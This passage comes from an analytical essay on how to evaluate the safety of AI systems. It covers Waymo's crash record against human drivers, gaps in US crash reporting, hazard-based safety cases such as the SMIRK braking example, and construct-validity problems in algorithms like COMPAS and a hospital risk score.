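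That is also the best case, since a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, not just no worse, takes far more. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives the RAND Corporation's figure for a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles in 2013 according to RAND, so the same formula requires only about 4 million injury-free miles. We can therefore learn a lot about injuries from fleet records long before we can learn anything about deaths.

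The derivation treats λ as constant, but robotaxi companies keep changing their software. After an update the fleet's λ is unknown, and the old miles are evidence about it only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. Restarting the count after every update is hardly practical, because at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in 2026, 275 million miles would take 69 weeks without an update. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, treats the constant-rate calculation as a check on optimism, since a claim that fails even when nothing has changed lacks adequate evidence. The post recommends asking instead how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers had before launch, since nobody develops a driverless car without precautions.

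Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases. It notes that splitting them by release would leave too few miles in each group, and that research on automatic braking also pools data, even across manufacturers. But pooling can hide a bad release. If a new version has driven 5% of the miles and causes injuries at three times the old rate, the pooled rate rises by only 10%. Waymo has had to recall software for particular faults while its overall crash rate stayed low.

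A better argument for counting miles driven by earlier versions is that the results have held up through many changes. Waymo (2026) cites Atlanta, which has its own road layouts and traffic patterns. Its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. Such results are evidence about how the company develops software as well as about any one version. Injury rates close to those of human drivers in a new city or after a major release would seriously weaken the argument.

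### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The human baseline uses police records and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury rate because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

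| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo shows its own intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table are calculated from its crash counts and treat the human rates as exact, which makes little difference because the human data cover billions of miles. The first row is based on 3 serious crashes for Waymo, against 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only from a police report, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get one in time. With so few cases, a handful of missing reports would change the estimate, though even six serious crashes would be a 90% reduction.

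The intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the baseline. For example, Waymo gives no interval for the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes is still about 74%.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide the main independent check in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. They read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas (rate ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). It had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile (ratio 0.19, 0.11 to 0.32), which almost matches Waymo's own figure. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Some categories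 had too few crashes to support any conclusion. For example, the ratio for crashes with cyclists was 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69), based on three crashes.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion, and they don't depend on crash reports to the government. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent car models with modern safety features. The comparison is not fully independent, because the reinsurer Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo.

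Waymo's human baseline for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at about 1.3. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its figure toward the dense districts where it drives. That weighting makes sense for a taxi service, but the exact percentage reduction in crashes depends heavily on it. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be about half the lower baseline.

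The record contains very little evidence about deaths. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result, so it groups deaths with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

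### What US crash reports leave out

NHTSA set up its crash reports mainly to find defects and order recalls. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that people treat such data as if they were designed to compare systems. The reports contain no mileage, so a company that drives more looks worse. Companies differ in how much they find out about a crash, and several reports may describe the same one. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents before starting their analysis. California's records of disengagements, when a test car's automation hands over control or a human takes over, are also hard to compare across companies, because each company chose its own routes and test plans. The state never meant the records to be used as a ranking.

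Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured some distortions in the federal reports. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects crashes from 2021 to 2024 marked "none" gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a misleading sign of damage. Tow trucks took away only the automated car in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159, because companies collect any car that can't resume driving, however light the damage.

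Driverless cars' injury record also looks better because some of the cars are empty. In Jang's comparison, 28% of the driverless crashes involved an injury, against 66% of the human ones. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This makes the airbag comparison more informative than the injury one on this point.

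The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, a problem that is harder to check. Jang used a language model to determine from the descriptions which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7. The descriptions also omit details. Companies named a police agency elsewhere in the form for 512 crashes, but the model classified 240 of these as too minor to report, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police.

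Teoh and colleagues relied on the same descriptions, so they may have counted too few Waymo crashes. But this would explain their whole result only if about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they excluded as too minor should have been counted. Only 16% of all the crashes they excluded had police involvement noted in the reports.

Lin and colleagues' argument rules out ranking companies by raw crash counts. It is a much weaker objection to comparing Waymo with human drivers, because Waymo publishes its miles, and Lin and colleagues accept that studies with a proper mileage figure give stronger evidence. They also point out that the organisation with the best data has an interest in the result. Even the insurers' institute had to take the mileage from Waymo, because no US rule requires companies to report it nationally. Nor can all companies be assumed to report in good faith. After a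 Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully.

Lin and colleagues add that a record supports claims only about the conditions in which a company collected it. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and includes little or no driving in snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Teoh and colleagues also warn against extending their result to new locations or other companies.

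### Who bears the risk of the test

To judge a system by its results in use, a company has to expose people to it before knowing how well it works, and many of them never agreed to take part. Pedestrians, unlike robotaxi passengers, don't choose to be near a self-driving car. Uber's test car killed one such pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged another after a different vehicle had thrown them into its path. Most platform users don't know which experiments they are in.

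A fleet as dangerous as the average US driver would be expected to kill three people over the 275 million miles of the zero-failure bound, and a fleet twice as dangerous would be expected to kill six.

Defenders of early release answer that people would have driven those miles anyway, and that human drivers would also have caused three deaths. On this view, delay harms people too, even if nobody can identify them. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Waymo estimates that its fleet, at 4 million miles a week, prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

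This is a strong argument for letting Waymo expand in conditions like those it already drives in, but a weak one for another company's first driverless mile, because it depends on the car already being safer than a human driver, and at that point there is no record to show that it is. A bad launch can also cause the delay it was supposed to avoid. Teoh and colleagues observe that one crash each was enough to shut down the Uber and Cruise programmes.

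Before Waymo puts a new version on the road, it tests the version against acceptance criteria and sets out its reasons in a safety case. It doesn't base the release decision on its fleet's crash record, which it uses afterward to check whether that process worked. The company says its comparison with human drivers isn't meant to establish what level of safety is acceptable.

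## The case for a safety argument built on hazards

Waymo's use of safety cases comes from an older engineering tradition. Safety engineers start with the ways the whole product could hurt somebody, then work back to the evidence they need before releasing it. They use a neural network's accuracy late in this process, as evidence for one step of the argument.

They work in this order because they think safety is a property of a whole system in a particular setting. A pedestrian detector that misses one person in a hundred may be acceptable in a car whose driver is watching the road, and unacceptable in the same car with nobody at the wheel, although its score hasn't changed. The best-known advocate of this view is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites her and describes accidents as the result of interactions among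 technology, people and organisations, rather than of one part breaking. The paper applies this idea to chatbots. A bot can pass every test of a single reply and still become unsafe over a long conversation, and a company can keep human reviewers who lack the time or authority to overrule it.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 grades malfunctions such as a dead sensor or a software bug. It is based on the assumption that the car would be safe if everything worked as designed. But a neural network can fail to recognise a person in an unusual coat even when the hardware works and the program runs exactly as its developers trained it to.

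ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning that engineers specified the wrong behaviour or that the system doesn't perform well enough. The weakness becomes dangerous when the car meets a triggering condition, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from the camera. Triggering conditions can include reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver stops watching the road because the car steers itself, or believes the automation is on when it is off.

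Engineers working to ISO 21448 test a self-driving car in the hazardous situations they know about, then search for others. They also have to estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous situation that nobody found. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the design or restrict where the car may drive.

### From a hazard to a requirement

A group at the University of York has turned this approach into a six-stage procedure for learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the stages from the safety requirements of the whole system to the deployment of the trained model. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues followed the procedure for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and published the complete safety case with the code and data in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022).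 SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car.

They first set very narrow operating conditions. The car drives on a single-lane country road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a person. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds.

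Next they held a workshop to identify hazards. Leveson's own method, STPA, has analysts ask whether each command in a system would be dangerous if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or too short or long. The SMIRK team settled on two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that isn't one, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. Without a driver, the rating for that hazard would be much worse. Ghost braking is less severe, but a driver can do almost nothing about it.

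The engineers then have to turn each hazard into a requirement that they can test. Suppose that a car gets onto a collision course with a pedestrian r times an hour, that the driver fails to brake in a share d of these encounters, and that the emergency brake fails in a share m. If the two failures are independent, collisions happen r × d × m times an hour. To keep that below an acceptable rate T, the engineers need

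m ≤ T / (r × d)

If there is one encounter per 1,000 hours, the driver fails one time in ten, and the acceptable rate is one collision per 10 million hours (all invented figures), the brake can fail in at most one encounter in 1,000. With no driver, d is 1 and the limit drops to one in 10,000. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) recommend deriving component targets in roughly this way. They use fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and suggest human performance as one possible basis for the overall target.

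Borg and colleagues required the network to identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. They took that figure from an illustration in the York guidance and checked afterwards, in simulated drives, that it was good enough. This shortcut makes the figure harder to trace back to the hazard.

### Where the held-out score comes in

The York procedure produces 34 documents, data sets and other items, including the held-out test results. A separate team runs the final held-out test on verification data that the developers never see. For SMIRK, engineers from a different company ran this test.

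A good score on the verification data supports the claim that the network detects pedestrians often enough in similar images. The other claims in the argument need other evidence. For example, experts reviewed whether the requirements followed from the hazards, and the team analysed whether the images covered the operating conditions.

The team also ran the complete braking system through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It detected the pedestrian at the first possible moment in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about a second to stop, so even perfect detection couldn't have prevented the collision. But some errors in the held-out test were harmless. The test counted a false detection when the network's box overlapped too little with the correct one, even where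 braking for the person inside the box would have been right.

Engineers then argue that the evidence is sufficient, and they should write down what would defeat that argument. The formula above assumes that the driver and the camera fail independently. If low sun dazzles both, the driver is most likely to fail in the same encounters as the camera, and the real collision rate is higher than the formula gives. Safety engineers call this possibility a defeater. Once a reviewer finds it, the engineers must show that it is rare, add a sensor that sunlight doesn't affect, or lower the limit on m.

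They also have to keep checking their assumptions after release. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector approved only for daylight, in a car that measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Hawkins and colleagues also require the system to watch for erroneous outputs from the model while it is in use.

### Why 99% detection may not be enough

The limit on m is a share of encounters, but a held-out score is usually a share of images. To convert one to the other, engineers need to know how the misses are distributed.

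Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that compensates for errors in single images by taking a majority vote over several consecutive ones. Suppose that a detector finds the pedestrian in 99% of images and the car votes over five. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing at least three of the five is about

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001

or one in 100,000, far below the limit of one in 1,000. Now suppose that the detector misses a few pedestrians in every image and never misses the rest. It still scores 99%, but the vote doesn't help, and the car fails to brake for one pedestrian in a hundred. That is ten times the limit.

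SMIRK's results include a real example of such clustering. The network sometimes mistook simple shapes, such as pyramids, for people, so the team added an anomaly filter to reject images that didn't resemble the training data. The table gives the results on the verification images before and after this change.

| Measure | Requirement | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
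| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Missed images of the man, any distance | no separate limit | 54 | 2,600 |
| Missed images of the woman, any distance | no separate limit | 74 | 87 |

The filter fixed the false detections and hardly changed the overall detection rate, but runs of five images with at least two misses became about 17 times as common. The verification data contained only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, and 92% of them were of the construction worker, perhaps because he looked least like the three figures in the training data.

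By the published counts, the filter raised the network's miss rate for the construction worker within 50 metres to between 8% and 9%, above the 7% limit. The team checked the limit for all pedestrians together and for the child, but not for the construction worker. In the finished system, an object stays rejected once the filter rejects it, whatever later images show, so one wrong rejection can stop the car from braking for that person.

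The fourth row of the table also shows a mistake in the safety case. The written requirement is that 99% of the five-image runs contain no more than one miss, but Borg and colleagues checked the results against a limit of 97%. The figure with the filter is 97.7%, so they concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements when it had failed this one.

How much the construction worker's miss rate matters depends on who is on the road. Dong and colleagues therefore weight test results by how people will use the system. If a share p_i of encounters is of type i, and the miss rate for that type is e_i, then

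overall miss rate = the sum of p_i × e_i over all types

Each of the three figures appeared in about a third of the verification images of pedestrians, so the overall rate was 3.2%. Most pedestrians beside roadworks may be construction workers, so the rate there could be more than twice as high.

Clustering also reduces the amount of evidence. The verification set has 208,884 images, but the pedestrian images come from only 1,848 simulated encounters. By the same reasoning as for miles without a death, showing with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most one in 1,000 encounters requires about 3,000 random encounters without a failure. The limit for the driverless version requires about 30,000. SMIRK's encounters were also not random, because the team generated them from a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances.

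### What each standard adds

ISO 21448 gives car makers a way to analyse harm that occurs without a malfunction. The 2022 edition extended the standard to all levels of driving automation and added a chapter on monitoring cars after release. It is still the current edition, although ISO had a working draft of a revision by July 2026.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It adds guidance on managing data, deriving requirements for a learned component and periodically reassessing the safety argument after release. ISO leaves hazard analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle. It gives principles for building a safety argument for each project rather than detailed requirements, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The 2024 version remains in force, but ISO marked it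 for revision in February 2026.

For vehicles that drive without human supervision, there is also UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, known as UL 4600. It covers the safety case for the whole product and lists topics that engineers should consider. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who developed it with Underwriters Laboratories, says the approach is flexible enough for a technology that is changing quickly. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to the lists. The third and current edition added self-driving trucks, as UL announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

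AMLAS is guidance, not a standard, and goes into the most detail about the learned component. Its 2021 version takes the system's safety requirements as given, so even a perfect AMLAS argument is of little use if those requirements are wrong. It also concentrates on models trained once on labelled examples, so it suits a pedestrian detector better than a feed that keeps learning from clicks or a bot that holds open-ended conversations.

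### Can a safety case become paperwork?

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the product, so its engineers have a reason to collect favourable evidence and stop when they have enough. Leveson has criticised safety cases for this reason, and thinks analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, one of which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who had prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

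The usual reply is independent review by people assigned to find defeaters. Hawkins and colleagues want testers to concentrate on borderline cases and known problems, and Borg and colleagues plan to use search algorithms to find failures. SMIRK's developers held two formal inspections and had a separate company do the verification, but these checks missed the mismatch between 99% and 97%. Outsiders can find it because the team published the requirements and results in full. They could not have found it from an accuracy figure alone. Review is probably worth much less when the company keeps the safety case confidential and chooses the reviewers.

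### Hazards that nobody lists

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, make a more basic objection. Traditional safety engineering assumes that a human can take over, that the machine behaves predictably and that engineers can define its surroundings. None of these assumptions holds for a self-driving car in a city. Some dangerous conditions may be unknowable in advance, and the surroundings change over time. Rueß and Burton therefore doubt that the statements in a safety case reliably reflect how safe the system is.

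SMIRK has this problem even in its tiny simulated world. The team tested ghost braking with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids because those were the shapes in the simulator's catalogue. The results give little evidence of how SMIRK would react to animals or blowing plastic bags.

Safety engineers reply that they can narrow the operating conditions, search for unknown hazards before release and monitor the system afterwards. These are good answers, but engineers who rely on monitoring accept much of the argument for judging systems by their results in use. They can't count hazards they haven't thought of, so they have to estimate how many remain largely by running the system and seeing what goes wrong.

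### Do safety cases reduce harm?

There is little data on whether safety cases reduce harm. Industries tend to introduce them together with new regulations and better equipment, which makes it hard to tell what caused any improvement. Waymo writes safety cases and has a low rate of injury crashes, but it also has good sensors and years of practice, and we can't tell from one company which of these mattered.

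Defenders can fairly answer that somebody has to decide whether to allow the first driverless mile before there is a fleet record, and that a written argument at least lets others check the reasoning. Investigators could also start collecting the missing data by checking after every serious crash whether the safety case had listed the cause. If it had, the engineers were wrong to think they had controlled the hazard. If it hadn't, their search for hazards was incomplete.

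## The case that tests measure the wrong thing

Somebody has to decide what a good result is before engineers can add test cases, count crashes or analyse hazards. This is fairly easy for a self-driving car, because a crash is close to what people want to avoid. But a company can't directly observe whether a feed is good for its users or whether a chatbot's advice helped, so it records clicks or graders' scores. Some critics think the worst failures start with this choice of measure, and with who uses the result and for what. If they are right, more data of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

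### From a score to a decision

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or a teacher's effectiveness. They pick something observable to stand for it, and construct validity is the degree to which that measurement captures the quality. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats machine learning benchmarks in the same way, as tests whose scores support a claim only when combined with further assumptions. A decision based on a score usually needs four inferences:

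1. Generalization: the model would do about as well on new cases from the same source.
2. Extrapolation: it would also do about as well on other relevant data sets and under other scoring rules.
3. Conceptualization: it is good at the task itself. The examples and the scoring rule have to reflect what people mean by the task.
4. Decision: somebody should act on the model's output in a particular way. The rule for acting has to serve its purpose, be fair to different groups and have no harmful wider effects compared with other rules.

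Hoeffding's bound covers only the first inference. Stress tests and data from another city help with the second, but neither shows that developers chose the right task or that acting on the output does any good.

ImageNet illustrates a problem with the third inference. About 20% of its pictures have several plausible labels, but only one counts as correct, so the organisers let models make five guesses. If the label is "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. Testing on more pictures would not fix this if they were scored the same way.

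### Labels, users and the people who get hurt

A label can differ from the outcome that matters. Suppose that a company trains a model to recognise whether a support chat solved the customer's problem, and labels a chat "solved" if the customer doesn't write again within a week. Customers who give up don't write again either. Let f be the model's answer, L the label and Y the truth. Whenever the label is wrong and the model agrees with it, the model is wrong too, so

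P(f ≠ Y) ≥ P(L ≠ Y) − P(f ≠ L)

If 20% of the labels are wrong and the model disagrees with 1% of all the labels, its true error rate is at least 19%. More chats labeled the same way may reduce the 1%, but not the 20%. An audit of Twitter looked for a similar gap between what users engage with and what they want.

People also behave differently when a model improves. Suppose that a car's steering software makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles and an alert driver fails to correct one in 100 of them, leaving one uncorrected mistake every 1,000 miles. An update then reduces the software's mistakes to one every 100 miles. The driver comes to trust the car, watches the road less and misses one mistake in five. Now one mistake goes uncorrected every 500 miles, twice as often as before, even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. The earlier formula for emergency braking, r × d ×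 m, treats the driver's failure rate d as fixed, but here d rises as the software improves. A trial of medical chatbots tested the same kind of gap between what a model can do and what people achieve with it.

The institution around the user matters as well. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Idaho used a formula to limit support for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The data behind it were so poor that the state had to throw out two thirds of the records. People could appeal, but the officials who heard the appeals thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's results.

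An improvement on average can leave some people worse off. Suppose that driverless taxis reduce a town's traffic injuries from 100 to 60 a year. Injuries to people in cars fall from 90 to 40, but injuries to pedestrians rise from 10 to 20. Counting the two groups separately would reveal this, and more miles would make both counts more precise. The town would still have to decide whether fewer injuries overall justify more injuries to pedestrians.

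Sometimes no amount of ordinary testing can avoid such a choice. COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both can be true. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right and u the share of reoffenders that the tool misses, then the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly rates as high risk is

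p/(1−p) × (1−v)/v × (1−u)

With v = 60% and u = 30%, this is 47% for a group in which half reoffend and 20% for a group in which 30% do. An imperfect tool can equalise these rates only by letting v or u differ between the groups. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) concludes that the two sides disagree about what fairness means. It argues that people should debate this openly as a question of values, because framing it mathematically shuts out many of those affected.

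### Checking what a measurement stands for

US hospitals use algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra care. One widely used algorithm based each patient's risk score on the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that patients with greater needs cost more. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

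A perfect prediction of cost would not have solved the problem. A held-out test checks only whether predicted costs match recorded costs, so Jacobs and Wallach propose borrowing checs from the social sciences. These are reliability, which means that repeated measurements agree if the quality being measured hasn't changed, and seven aspects of construct validity.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
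| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Does the measurement cover the whole quality and nothing else? | Care costs reflect access to care as well as health |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measurements of the quality? | A teacher with excellent reviews from colleagues and parents got a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | Predicted costs followed race in a way that patients' health did not justify |
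| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the quality? | Income alone makes rich students look poor, though their health is usually good |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools that judged teachers by test scores encouraged teaching to the test |

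*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* objects that a conventional validity check would have passed the hospital algorithm, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That is true if the construct is use, but the hospitals wanted to measure need. Once the construct is stated as need, cost fails several of the checks in the table.

### Uses to refuse whatever the accuracy

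Jacobs and Wallach say that people should not use a measurement where its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. This can rule out a use even if the measurement is accurate. For example, some people object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit, and a more accurate forecast would not remove that objection.

Raji and colleagues address a different problem, that critics and regulators often assume AI products work. They examined 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and found some tasks that no model could do. One is judging from a photograph whether somebody is a criminal. A network might score well on held-out photographs of convicts and other people, but the score would reflect whom the police arrest and courts convict, or how the photographs were taken. Another is predicting where crimes will happen, because complete records of crime don't exist and never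 will. Raji and colleagues conclude that products that don't work should not be allowed to affect people's lives.

Their cases come from a database that journalists helped to compile, so they can't show how common such failures are. Many of the cases also fit the other views. For example, one company recalled a smoke alarm because people could accidentally switch it off with a wave of the hand, a flaw that a hazard analysis should have caught. AI has become far more capable since 2021, and some tasks it failed at then may now be feasible, but this doesn't help when nobody has a valid way to check the answer.

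Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the broadest case for refusal in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They chose eight such systems, including a hiring tool, a life insurance risk tool and COMPAS, and tested seven objections against each.

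Some objections are about accuracy. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an advertised AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside study measured 0.63. Other objections would remain even if the predictions were perfect. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but its help would be wasted if the student is leaving only to move to another city. A proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant. This gave people with kidney disease a reason not to look after their kidneys, since they were more likely to get a transplant if their kidneys failed while they were young.

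Wang and colleagues would treat these systems as illegitimate by default, though they don't call for an outright ban. Developers would have to justify each system by answering 27 questions before release. The evidence for this proposal is uneven. For the life insurance tool, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence for each of their seven objections, and some of it came from similar products or their own reasoning. They attribute such gaps partly to companies' secrecy, which is a good reason to demand answers but doesn't show that the tool fails.

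Wang and colleagues' argument also covers less than it first seems to. A face search tries to identify somebody, not predict what they will do, and a self-driving car doesn't make the kind of decision about individuals that Wang and colleagues have in mind. A feed does predict what each user will do and acts on the prediction, but they accept that low-stakes uses, such as choosing whom to show travel offers, need less justification. So anyone who argues for refusing these products has to make the case for each use separately.

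### Better proxies and fallible humans

Defenders of testing reply that every measurement uses a proxy. Even measured height depends on whether the person is wearing shoes, and standing height is the wrong measurement for designing a wheelchair user's kitchen. They argue that rejecting a test because its proxy is imperfect would mean rejecting all measurement.

They can also compare a poor proxy with a better one. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the maker of the hospital algorithm worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to predict patients' chronic illnesses as well as their costs, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, but the manufacturer had confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients.

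I think this reply mostly works for the hospital algorithm, because the researchers had separate data on illness and could see that cost was a poor proxy for it. The reply is weaker where no such data exist. A second model that also predicts arrests would probably agree with COMPAS, but both would miss the same unreported crimes.

Another reply is that human decision-makers often do worse. Judges and doctors are inconsistent and can be biased, and since the 1950s psychologists have found that simple formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. If a court stops using a risk score, somebody still has to decide whom to detain. Wang and colleagues accept that the alternatives matter, but they cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as the COMPAS risk score. A formula with two inputs also matched COMPAS, which uses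 137. So even where a formula predicts better than a judge, the court may not need a complicated one.

Comparing algorithms with humans can also measure the wrong thing. If researchers score a judge and an algorithm on how well they predict arrests, a judge who also considers whether a defendant will lose a job or a home while in jail will score worse, even if the judge's decisions are better. The comparison is much more convincing for cars, because researchers can count injuries for both human drivers and self-driving cars.

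### Accurate in use and still harmful

Most failures after release are consistent with both this view and the others. If accuracy falls when new people use a product, the developers may have tested it on the wrong population. A system that stays as accurate in use as it was in testing but still harms people would be better evidence that tests measure the wrong thing.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer, then decides to reserve it for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helps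 most.

In an invented example, 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. Of the slow group, 70% survive six months with or without treatment. Of the fast group, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without.

| | Everyone treated | Only the slow group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in the slow group | 350 | 350 |
| Survivors in the fast group | 250 | 150 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

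Under the new policy, 100 fewer patients survive to six months, but the model's AUC goes up because the two groups now differ more. A model can also look worse because it helped patients. If doctors give an effective drug to those with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have one, so the model's predictions appear less accurate.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove something similar about calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. In their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed anybody's outcome, so it was useless for choosing treatment. These proofs show that a stable score is poor evidence of benefit, but not how often accurate models do harm in practice.

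The hospital algorithm comes closest to a real example of a test measuring the wrong thing. Cost looked like an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, but the algorithm directed help away from sicker Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who qualified for help, though they did not measure how much illness resulted from missing it. A stronger study would randomly assign hospitals to use such a system or not, then record both its accuracy and the patients' health. Wrongful arrests after face searches would support this view only if the software had been as accurate in use as it was in laboratory tests.

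## Self-driving cars: can a test set contain the situations that matter?

It is fairly easy to agree on which outcomes a self-driving car should avoid, but harder to find the right situations to test. Recordings of past driving can miss important situations because new scenes keep appearing, and because a driving program's own mistakes take the car to places where the recorded driver never went.

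### How small mistakes grow

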